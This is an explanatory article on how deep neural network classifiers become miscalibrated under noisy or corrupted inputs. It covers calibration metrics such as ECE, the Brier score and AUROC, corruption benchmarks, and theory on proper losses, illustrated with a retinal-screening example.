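# Calibration error of deep networks under noisy inputs and the effect of training objectives

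## What calibration means and what counts as a noisy input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Classifiers built from deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable numbers, or weights) usually also give each class a probability, and users often act on those probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. A network can be well calibrated on data like its training data but poorly calibrated when the input is grainy, blurred or badly lit, usually because accuracy falls faster than confidence. One way to reduce this miscalibration is to change the quantity that training minimises.

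### Confidence and calibration

Take a network that assigns a photograph of a retina to one of three classes: healthy, mild disease or severe disease. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability (here, healthy), and its confidence is that probability, 0.67. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

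Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that the softmax output has the form of a probability distribution but is not necessarily the true one, so an answer given with confidence 0.67 may not have a 67% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, answers given with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. The network is overconfident if only 60 are right and underconfident if 95 are.

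Suppose a clinic accepts the network's answer when confidence is at least 0.9 and sends every other photograph to a doctor. Among 1,000 accepted photographs with an average confidence of 0.95, the clinic expects about 50 mistakes. If accuracy is only 0.80, there are 200 mistakes, and no doctor reviews them. Underconfidence is less harmful here, since it mostly wastes doctors' time on photographs the network would have classified correctly.

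A perfectly calibrated network can still be useless to the clinic. For example, it could answer "healthy" for everyone, with confidence equal to the share of healthy patients. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in general form. Researchers therefore read accuracy alongside the usual summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Most of them check only the probability of the class the network chose. Stricter definitions, set out in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026), require correct probabilities for each class separately or for all classes jointly.

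### Training objectives and temperature scaling

Training sets a network's weights by minimising a number, the training objective, over a large set of labelled examples. For classifiers the standard objective is cross-entropy, or negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. If the retina above really is healthy, it contributes −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. At a probability of 0.99 it would contribute about 0.01. Raising the probability from 0.67 to 0.99 therefore lowers the objective, even though the network's answer was already correct.

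In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network (LeNet) had an ECE of 4.85%. A newer, more accurate 110-layer network (ResNet) had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration worsened with greater depth and width, with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

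They did offer a mechanism. A large network can classify almost every training example correctly, and after that point the only way to lower cross-entropy is to raise confidence. In one of their training runs the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the same images got worse. So the overconfidence came bundled with better answers, and stopping the training early would have given some of them up. (Some more recent image models err in the other direction and start out underconfident, so the 2017 result describes a generation of networks and not a law.)

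The remedy that Guo and colleagues favoured leaves the network alone. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the confidence in the retina example drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answers and the accuracy do too. To fit $T$, one freezes the trained network and searches for the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. The search involves one unknown and takes a fraction of a second. Fitting $T$ this way cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. According to Penso, fitting $T$ to minimise calibration error directly can reduce that error further.

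Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive later. A temperature fitted on clean photographs may not suit noisy ones, and Ovadia and colleagues found that it often does not.

Changing the objective is a more invasive alternative, because it acts on all the weights. The usual recipe keeps cross-entropy, or something like it, and adds a penalty:

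$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

Here $R$ measures something undesirable and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For example, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) uses an $R$ that grows when the network gives different probabilities to examples that lie close together in its internal representation. Horowitz and Gal warn that strong smoothing can lower ECE while reducing accuracy. Most penalties of this type have this trade-off, and a low ECE alone doesn't reveal it.

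### What counts as a noisy input

Input noise is damage to the input that leaves its true class unchanged. For example, a grainy photograph of a diseased retina still shows a diseased retina. Several related problems have similar names, but findings about one may not apply to the others.

Label noise means that some labels in the training or validation data are wrong. Penso gives medical examples in which physicians disagree about an image or software extracts the wrong diagnosis from a written report. In the simplest model, each label has a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) tests label noise and input noise separately on a small set of handwritten digits. In one test, the images are clean but up to 40% of the training labels are wrong. In another, networks trained on clean data are tested on images with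 added random noise.

Wholly unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a house number given to the retina network, have no right answer among the network's options, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. Ovadia and colleagues gave such inputs to networks trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and could report only how spread out or how confident the probabilities were.

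Adversarial noise is a small distortion that someone designs to fool one particular classifier, so it tests worst-case performance. Average performance is the natural measure for ordinary input noise, which nobody designs.

Input noise is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between training data and later data. Researchers often class it more narrowly as covariate shift, which Dong and colleagues define as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P_s(X) \neq P_t(X)$, with no change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P_s(Y|X) = P_t(Y|X)$. Noise fits this definition somewhat loosely, because heavy noise can hide the blood vessels on which a diagnosis depends, so that the pixels no longer determine the label even though the label itself is unchanged. To stay calibrated, a network would have to become less confident.

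Distribution shift doesn't always worsen calibration. Dong and colleagues prove that calibration stays the same if and only if, among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same before and after the shift. In their example, a single input variable is centred on −0.5 in training and +0.5 in testing. The true class probabilities and the network's outputs are both symmetric around zero, so the shift doesn't affect calibration. Noise on photographs rarely meets this condition, because it tends to remove information.

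### The standard corrupted test sets

Most of the evidence on images comes from test sets of photographs corrupted by software, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C is built from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and in ten classes. The main set of corruptions has 15 types in four families, and each family has one extra type that developers can use for tuning.

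| Family | Main types | What they imitate | Extra type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured glass, a moving camera | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, stretched image regions, enlargement, file compression | saturation |

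Each corruption type has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so the 15 main types give 75 combinations. Mild corruption can do negligible damage, while strong corruption can make the object hard to recognize. With the extra types, rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* lists 19 corruptions at five severities, or 950,000 images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended these images for testing only. A network trained on the same corruptions will look more robust than it is, so they ask researchers not to do this, and to disclose it if they do. This rule makes it harder to compare training methods that add their own noise, because Gaussian noise in training resembles one of the test corruptions much more than it resembles another, such as fog.

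The original benchmark scored error rates, not confidence. Ovadia and colleagues used the corruptions for a large comparison of calibration, with 16 types at five severities. Only three of the 15 main types are noise in the narrow sense, but papers on calibration commonly average over all of them, and the average can be misleading. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the noise family inflated confidence more than any other, with an average overconfidence of 0.38.

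Corruption also affects calibration unevenly on medical images. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports that it raised the ECE of the medical model LLaVA-Med by 0.128 on average on a set of retinal photographs, and by 0.418 in the worst case. On a set of chest X-rays, the increase never exceeded 0.038 for any model. Models could still be good at ranking likely cases above unlikely ones when their probabilities were wrong. The clinic with its 0.9 threshold would therefore not discover the problem by checking ranking alone.

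### Four meanings of "alignment"

Papers on this subject often describe their objectives as aligning something, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some papers, including Horowitz and Gal's, define calibration in terms of confidence and accuracy. Accuracy is hard to include in a training objective because a single example is either right or wrong, so some methods substitute another quantity. In *Multiclass Alignment of Confidence and Certainty for Network Calibration*, Kugathasan and Khan (2023) run each example through the last part of the network several times while randomly switching off some of its units. They count a prediction as certain if the logits barely change between runs. Their penalty is the gap between average confidence and average certainty for each class. Certainty in this sense is different from accuracy, and the method relies on an observed correlation between certainty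 and calibration error.

Some training objectives penalise differences between a model's outputs for a clean input and for a noisy copy of it. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds slight noise or blur to each training image and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions for the original and altered images. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared several such distance measures and preferred the squared difference between logits. In their CIFAR-10 test with altered image texture, accuracy under the worst alteration rose from 38.3% with ordinary training to 79.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 82.0%. Training on altered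 images without the penalty gave 76.5% and 86.3% respectively, so adding the penalty raised accuracy under the worst alteration by about three points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four.

Matching outputs also does not guarantee calibration. If the correct confidence is 0.9 for the clean photograph and 0.6 for the noisy copy, forcing the two to agree makes at least one of them wrong, unless the same training also makes the network more accurate on noisy photographs.

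In domain adaptation, alignment is between labeled source data and unlabeled target data from the new setting. *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds a loss that shrinks the difference between the correlations of the network's internal signals on the two sets. The aim is accuracy in the new setting, but Penso cites evidence that current methods of this type tend to worsen calibration as they improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues argue that calibration does not require the whole input distributions to match.

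For language models, alignment usually means training towards answers that people prefer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate model to score answers, then raises the expected score while penalising drift from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither objective has a term for whether confidence matches accuracy, so calibration can worsen even as the model's answers become more preferred. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that direct preference optimisation pushes models towards overconfidence.

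This leaves open whether any training objective can keep confidence close to accuracy as inputs get noisier without lowering accuracy. Accuracy and calibration on clean inputs matter too. The clinic would gain little from a network that was appropriately uncertain about grainy photographs but had become worse at reading sharp ones.

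## How calibration error is measured

To compare training objectives, researchers need a number for how far confidence is from accuracy. The ECE measures departures from top-label calibration, the kind that concerns only the class the network chose. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the network's answer, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, this requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

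Nobody can check this directly on a test set. Confidence varies continuously, so there may be only one answer with confidence 0.8731, and that answer is simply right or wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of sorting answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and comparing averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

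Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. Within that bin, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence of all answers.

Suppose the retina network classifies 100 clean photographs. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.70, and 28 are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so the ECE is 0.

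Now add noise to the same photographs. The network gives 50 answers at 0.95, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 0.70, of which 25 are right:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.70 - 0.95| + 0.5 \times |0.50 - 0.70| = 0.225$$

The network was less confident on some photographs, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.825, while its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.60. If a clinic accepted answers with a confidence of 0.9 or above, its error rate on accepted photographs would rise from 5% to 30%.

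### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A bin on the diagonal is perfectly calibrated, one below it is overconfident, and one above it is underconfident. In the example, the clean bins are at (0.95, 0.95) and (0.70, 0.70), and the noisy bins are at (0.95, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.50). The ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

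Guo and colleagues warn that the standard reliability diagram doesn't show how many samples each bin contains, so a bin with three photographs looks the same as one with three thousand. In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) suggest adding each bin's share of the data to the plot. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, because the midpoint can mislead when the answers cluster at one end of the bin.

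### Variants of the calibration error

Lane's review covers 82 calibration metrics. Papers still usually report expected calibration error (ECE), according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field. Most of the common alternatives change one part of the ECE formula.

**Equal-mass bins.** Calibration error is usually measured with 15 bins of equal width. On easy image sets nearly all confidences are close to 1, so the top bin holds most of the test set and the lower bins hold only a few answers each. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulated outputs modelled on real networks, for which they could calculate the true calibration error. Equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true error with every binned metric they tried.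 In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), rankings of recalibration methods for a network trained on CIFAR-10 were also more consistent with equal-mass bins, with a mean rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.37 for equal-width bins. However, equal-mass bins become wide where answers are scarce, and a wide bin can hide variation in accuracy.

**Classwise error.** Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. The 10% matters a great deal, and top-label ECE ignores it. Classwise ECE treats each class in turn as a yes-or-no question, computes an ECE for it and averages over the $K$ classes:

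$$\text{cwECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_{mk} - \text{conf}_{mk}\bigr|$$

In this formula, $\text{acc}_{mk}$ is the share of cases in the bin that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}_{mk}$ is the average probability given to that class. With 1,000 classes, most of these probabilities are tiny, and so are the gaps between $\text{acc}_{mk}$ and $\text{conf}_{mk}$, which lowers the average. Lane describes a version that drops probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

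*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) argues for checking the whole set of probabilities together. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for tumour grades 1 to 4 both have confidence 0.5, but the chance of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

**Root-mean-square and maximum error.** The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. If a tenth of the answers are off by 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the ECE is 0.05 but the root-mean-square error is 0.16. In the noisy retina example the gaps are similar, so the two measures are nearly equal (0.225 and 0.226). The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.25. It suits users who care about the worst case, but a bin with very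 few answers can determine it, so *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a training objective for calibration, leaves it out of the evaluation.

ECE takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed error does so by keeping the sign of each gap. In Lane's convention (accuracy minus confidence), a negative value means overconfidence, and the noisy example scores −0.225. The choice of bins doesn't affect the signed error, because the weighted gaps add up to overall accuracy minus mean confidence. If the signed error is smaller in magnitude than the ECE, the network is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

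The sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy matters especially in tests under noise. Suppose a network is underconfident by 0.06 on clean photographs and loses accuracy faster than confidence as noise increases. Its ECE first falls towards zero, so mild noise appears to improve calibration if ECE is the only measure. ECE then rises as the network becomes overconfident.

### Sample size, bins and bias

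A perfectly calibrated network almost never has an ECE of exactly zero. If ten answers each have a true 0.70 chance of being right, exactly seven are right only about 27% of the time, and every other outcome leaves a gap between accuracy and confidence. These chance gaps don't cancel, because the formula uses their absolute values. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated network on a million test sets of 200 examples each, and its ECE was systematically and substantially above zero. They found that this bias grows as the true error shrinks, so the better a training method calibrates a network, the larger the share of its reported ECE that comes from chance. The bias also shrinks as the test set grows, so ECEs from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

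A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would be expected to produce. Kumar and colleagues analyse this one, which comes from weather forecasting:

$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates how much a bin's accuracy varies from sample to sample. In the noisy example, it lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.226 to 0.216. In the clean example, the estimated squared error is about −0.003. This negative value is harmless, because an unbiased estimator must sometimes fall below zero when the true error is zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a model with $B$ distinct outputs, the number of test examples needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$.

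Roelofs and colleagues propose another way to measure calibration error, which keeps adding equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. For each of ten networks, they used standard ECE and their own metric to choose among three recalibration methods. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and their metric did so for seven.

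Even good estimators need a lot of data. In the same paper's simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images for each corruption at each severity, so a one-point difference in ECE on a single corruption and severity is weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

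Binning can also bias the result downwards, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a bin contains 50 answers with confidence 0.92, all of them right, and 50 with confidence 0.98, of which 45 are right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, although each group is off by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins there are cases with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured a recalibrated ImageNet network and found a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

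Wide bins can make the measured calibration error too low, while bins with few samples can make it too high. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the total bias and the number of bins that minimises these bounds. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins increased with the size of the test set.

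Other methods do without bins. Smooth versions of ECE replace each bin with a weighted average over answers of similar confidence, so that a tiny change in one confidence cannot make the result jump. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that predicts the correct probabilities from the network's outputs, and measures the distance between the two. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) have a particularly simple proposal in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. Sort the answers by confidence, take each answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence, multiply this by the same quantity for the next answer in the list, and average the products:

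$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i - Z_i)(Y_{i+1} - Z_{i+1})$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome and $Z_i$ the confidence. With perfect calibration, each factor averages zero and so does the product. If the network is overconfident around some confidence level, neighbouring factors both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The result estimates the squared calibration error and on average does not exceed it.

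Chatterjee and Barber also restate a result that limits every method, including theirs. Without assumptions about how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence, no estimator of the squared error is reliable for all data, however large the test set. For a network whose outputs cover a range around 0.5, there is always some distribution on which the average estimate is off by about 0.125 or more. In practice accuracy probably varies fairly smoothly, so calibration error is still worth measuring, with the assumptions stated.

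Statistical tests can assess whether a measured error could be due to chance. Widmann and colleagues argue that calibration errors have no meaningful scale, and turn them into such tests. Each test gives the probability of seeing an error at least as large as the measured one if the network were perfectly calibrated. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, popular in medicine, compares expected and observed counts in ten bins. These tests are most useful with small samples, such as a few hundred photographs from one hospital. As Lane points out, every real network fails if the sample is large enough, and then the size of the error is what matters.

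### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

A proper scoring rule judges the probabilities directly, without bins, and its expected value is lowest when they are the true ones. The Brier score of one example is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives a retina probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the retina is healthy, the score is 0.33² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.17. If the disease is in fact severe, it is about 1.33. Some papers, including the one by Ovadia and colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, so published Brier scores can differ by that factor.

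The score splits into three parts: uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. The split is easiest to follow when the only question is whether the answer was right. With $a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

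Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when the network's confidence separates answers that are usually right from answers that are often wrong. The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do in the retina example. The Brier score in that example is 0.1275 − 0.015 + 0 = 0.1125 for the clean photographs and 0.24 − 0.01 + 0.051 = 0.281 for the noisy ones. Miscalibration accounts for 0.051 of the 0.169 rise, and most of the rest comes from lower accuracy, which increases the uncertainty term. A worse Brier score under noise therefore does not by itself show worse calibration.

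(In the version with all classes, uncertainty depends only on how common each class is. Noise doesn't change the labels, so lost accuracy appears there as lost resolution.)

Negative log-likelihood, the cross-entropy that most networks minimise in training, is also a proper score, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. In the right-or-wrong version, the penalty for a wrong prediction is 3.0 at confidence 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. If the network gives the true class a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. A few mislabelled test images can therefore dominate the result. Ovadia and colleagues describe this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback, but they also note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work.

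### Why ECE needs other measures beside it

A network that always predicts the base rate is calibrated but useless, and measuring its accuracy usually reveals the problem. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) describes a way to calibrate a network with uninformative confidences that accuracy cannot reveal, because the network's answers stay the same. Chidambaram and Ge kept every answer of a trained ImageNet network but replaced every confidence with a single number, the network's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They then tested it on 40,000 other images.

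| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14 | 9.42 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant easily beats temperature scaling when judged by accuracy and ECE, but it discards all information about which answers to trust, and both proper scores get worse. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and some form of ECE. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which others have since confirmed, but they want every new paper to include a proper score. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on recalibrating groups of networks, reports both proper scores and warns that uninformative models can trivially minimise ECE.

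A proper score isn't always enough under noise, though. The same trick, setting every confidence to the accuracy of 0.60, improves the right-or-wrong Brier score on the 100 noisy retina photographs from 0.281 to 0.240. Removing the miscalibration lowers the score by 0.051, while losing the resolution raises it by only 0.010. But the result is useless to the clinic, because no answer's confidence reaches 0.9 and every photograph goes to a doctor.

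A ranking measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does detect this. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.74 for the clean photographs, 0.60 for the noisy ones, and 0.50 (chance level) when confidence is constant.

Selective-prediction error is closer to what the clinic wants to know. It is the error rate among the answers the network keeps after handing over its least confident ones. Ovadia and colleagues plot accuracy on the kept answers for a range of confidence thresholds. If the clinic keeps the more confident half of the network's answers on the noisy photographs, 30% of the kept answers are wrong, compared with 40% overall.

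Ranking measures such as AUROC test whether correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones, which ECE does not, but they ignore whether confidence matches accuracy. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot replace a calibration error. AUROC also depends on which mistakes a network makes, and a more accurate network can have a lower AUROC if its remaining mistakes are hard to distinguish from correct predictions. Results tables should therefore include accuracy, a calibration error, a proper score and a ranking measure.

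ECE results also call for caution when a method targets ECE itself. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, fitting the temperature to a calibration error designed like ECE gave much lower ECEs than fitting it to variants with other designs. On ImageNet, averaging absolute instead of squared gaps during fitting was enough to halve the ECE. Training penalties built from ECE may have the same advantage, so a fair evaluation needs a metric they did not optimise.

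### What a fair test under noise reports

ECE should be reported separately for each noise severity. If the bins are the same, the ECE of the pooled data cannot exceed the weighted average of the separate ECEs, and it can be far lower when underconfidence on mild noise cancels overconfidence on strong noise. Ovadia and colleagues do this well by plotting the median, quartiles and extremes of the ECE across corruption types at each severity, so that a single corruption type with very high ECE remains visible.

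These figures should be reported with the sign of the gap and the results on clean inputs. Suppose a new training objective lowers every confidence in the retina example by 0.2 and changes nothing else. The ECE on noisy photographs falls from 0.225 to 0.025, but on clean photographs it rises from 0 to 0.20, entirely from underconfidence.

Training results also depend on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A fair comparison trains each method several times with different random seeds and reports the spread. Ovadia and colleagues did ten runs in their experiment on handwritten digits. Resampling the test images, as Kumar and colleagues did 1,000 times, measures how much the result depends on which images happened to be in the test set. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

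Researchers should choose all settings without looking at the noisy test set, including the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty, the temperature, the amount of noise added in training and the point at which training stops. Choosing the $\lambda$ with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10-C partly fits the method to those corruptions. Researchers can instead tune on clean held-out images, or on the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, provided those types are left out of the final average. They should tune the baseline just as carefully, including fitting its temperature on clean held-out images. Otherwise they may credit a new objective with an improvement that temperature scaling alone would have produced.

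## What theory says about noise, loss functions and confidence

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimises it should in principle be calibrated without an extra penalty or later correction. The theory shows when this holds and why it fails once the inputs are noisier than the training data.

### Why a proper loss should give calibration

Take a photograph with a true probability $q$ of showing disease, and let the network predict $p$. The expected cross-entropy is

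$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and its derivative with respect to $p$ is zero only at $p=q$. If $q$ is 0.7, predicting 0.7 costs 0.61 on average and predicting 0.9 costs 0.76. Squared loss has its minimum in the same place, because the derivative of its expected value is $2(p-q)$.

A model that could choose $p$ freely for every input, with unlimited data, would therefore reach the lowest loss by predicting the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Real models choose from a limited family of functions, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the lowest-loss model in such a family can be miscalibrated. In their counterexample the input is a single number, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. Between −1 and 1 the true probability is exactly 0.5. Logistic regression, which is a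 network with no hidden layers, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 over that interval, so the model is badly miscalibrated despite minimising a proper loss. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be calibrated, but at a higher loss.

Their precise condition concerns remapping the finished model's outputs. For two classes and squared loss, let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability and $y$ the label, 0 or 1. The post-processing gap is the most that a gentle remapping $\kappa$ of the predictions could lower the expected loss:

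$$\text{pGap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,(y-f(x))^2-\inf_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\,(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2$$

"Gentle" means that the adjustment $\kappa(v)-v$ changes no faster than $v$ itself. Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error (smCE), a relative of the ECE without bins. It is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$ over all weightings $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and have slope at most 1. They prove that

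$$\text{smCE}(f)^2\le\text{pGap}(f)\le 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

For example, if no gentle remapping can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. Conversely, if the calibration error is small, a remapping can lower the loss only slightly. Cross-entropy has a similar pair of bounds, with the remapping applied to the logits. A model can be far from the true probabilities and still have a small calibration error, as long as adjusting its confidence would not fix its mistakes.

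This suggests why deep networks can be calibrated when logistic regression isn't. A few extra layers can perform a gentle remapping, so a well-trained deep network should already have made any easy gain from one. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training with a suitable penalty on complexity. For ordinary gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in practice), they conjecture it, and describe the conjecture as informal and speculative.

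### Finite data and overfitting

The bounds above use the expected loss over the whole population, but training uses only a sample. If a network fits its training set almost perfectly, remapping its predictions may not lower the training loss but may still greatly lower the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident while later ones were better calibrated. The older networks memorised small datasets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. With massive datasets the two losses are close.

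Overconfidence also has causes other than memorisation. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study logistic regression under seemingly ideal conditions, where a logistic model generated the labels and there are many more examples than weights. They prove that the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. With $n$ examples and $d$ weights, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the data about halves it. The fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the training labels, so the model is confident about patterns that don't recur in new data.

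The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, no regularisation, and numbers of examples and weights that grow together. Overconfidence isn't inevitable even in this setting, since Bai and colleagues construct a different output function, with a matching loss, that gives underconfidence at some confidence levels. Penalising large weights generally reduces calibration error in their setting, but they note that the best penalty for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

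Choosing when to stop training raises a related conflict. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after ideal recalibration. Stopping at the lowest validation loss minimises neither error. The paper proposes stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and then correcting the confidence.

### A worked example with noise

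Noise can ruin a model's calibration even when none of these problems arises and the model is exactly right about its training distribution. A small example shows the size of the effect.

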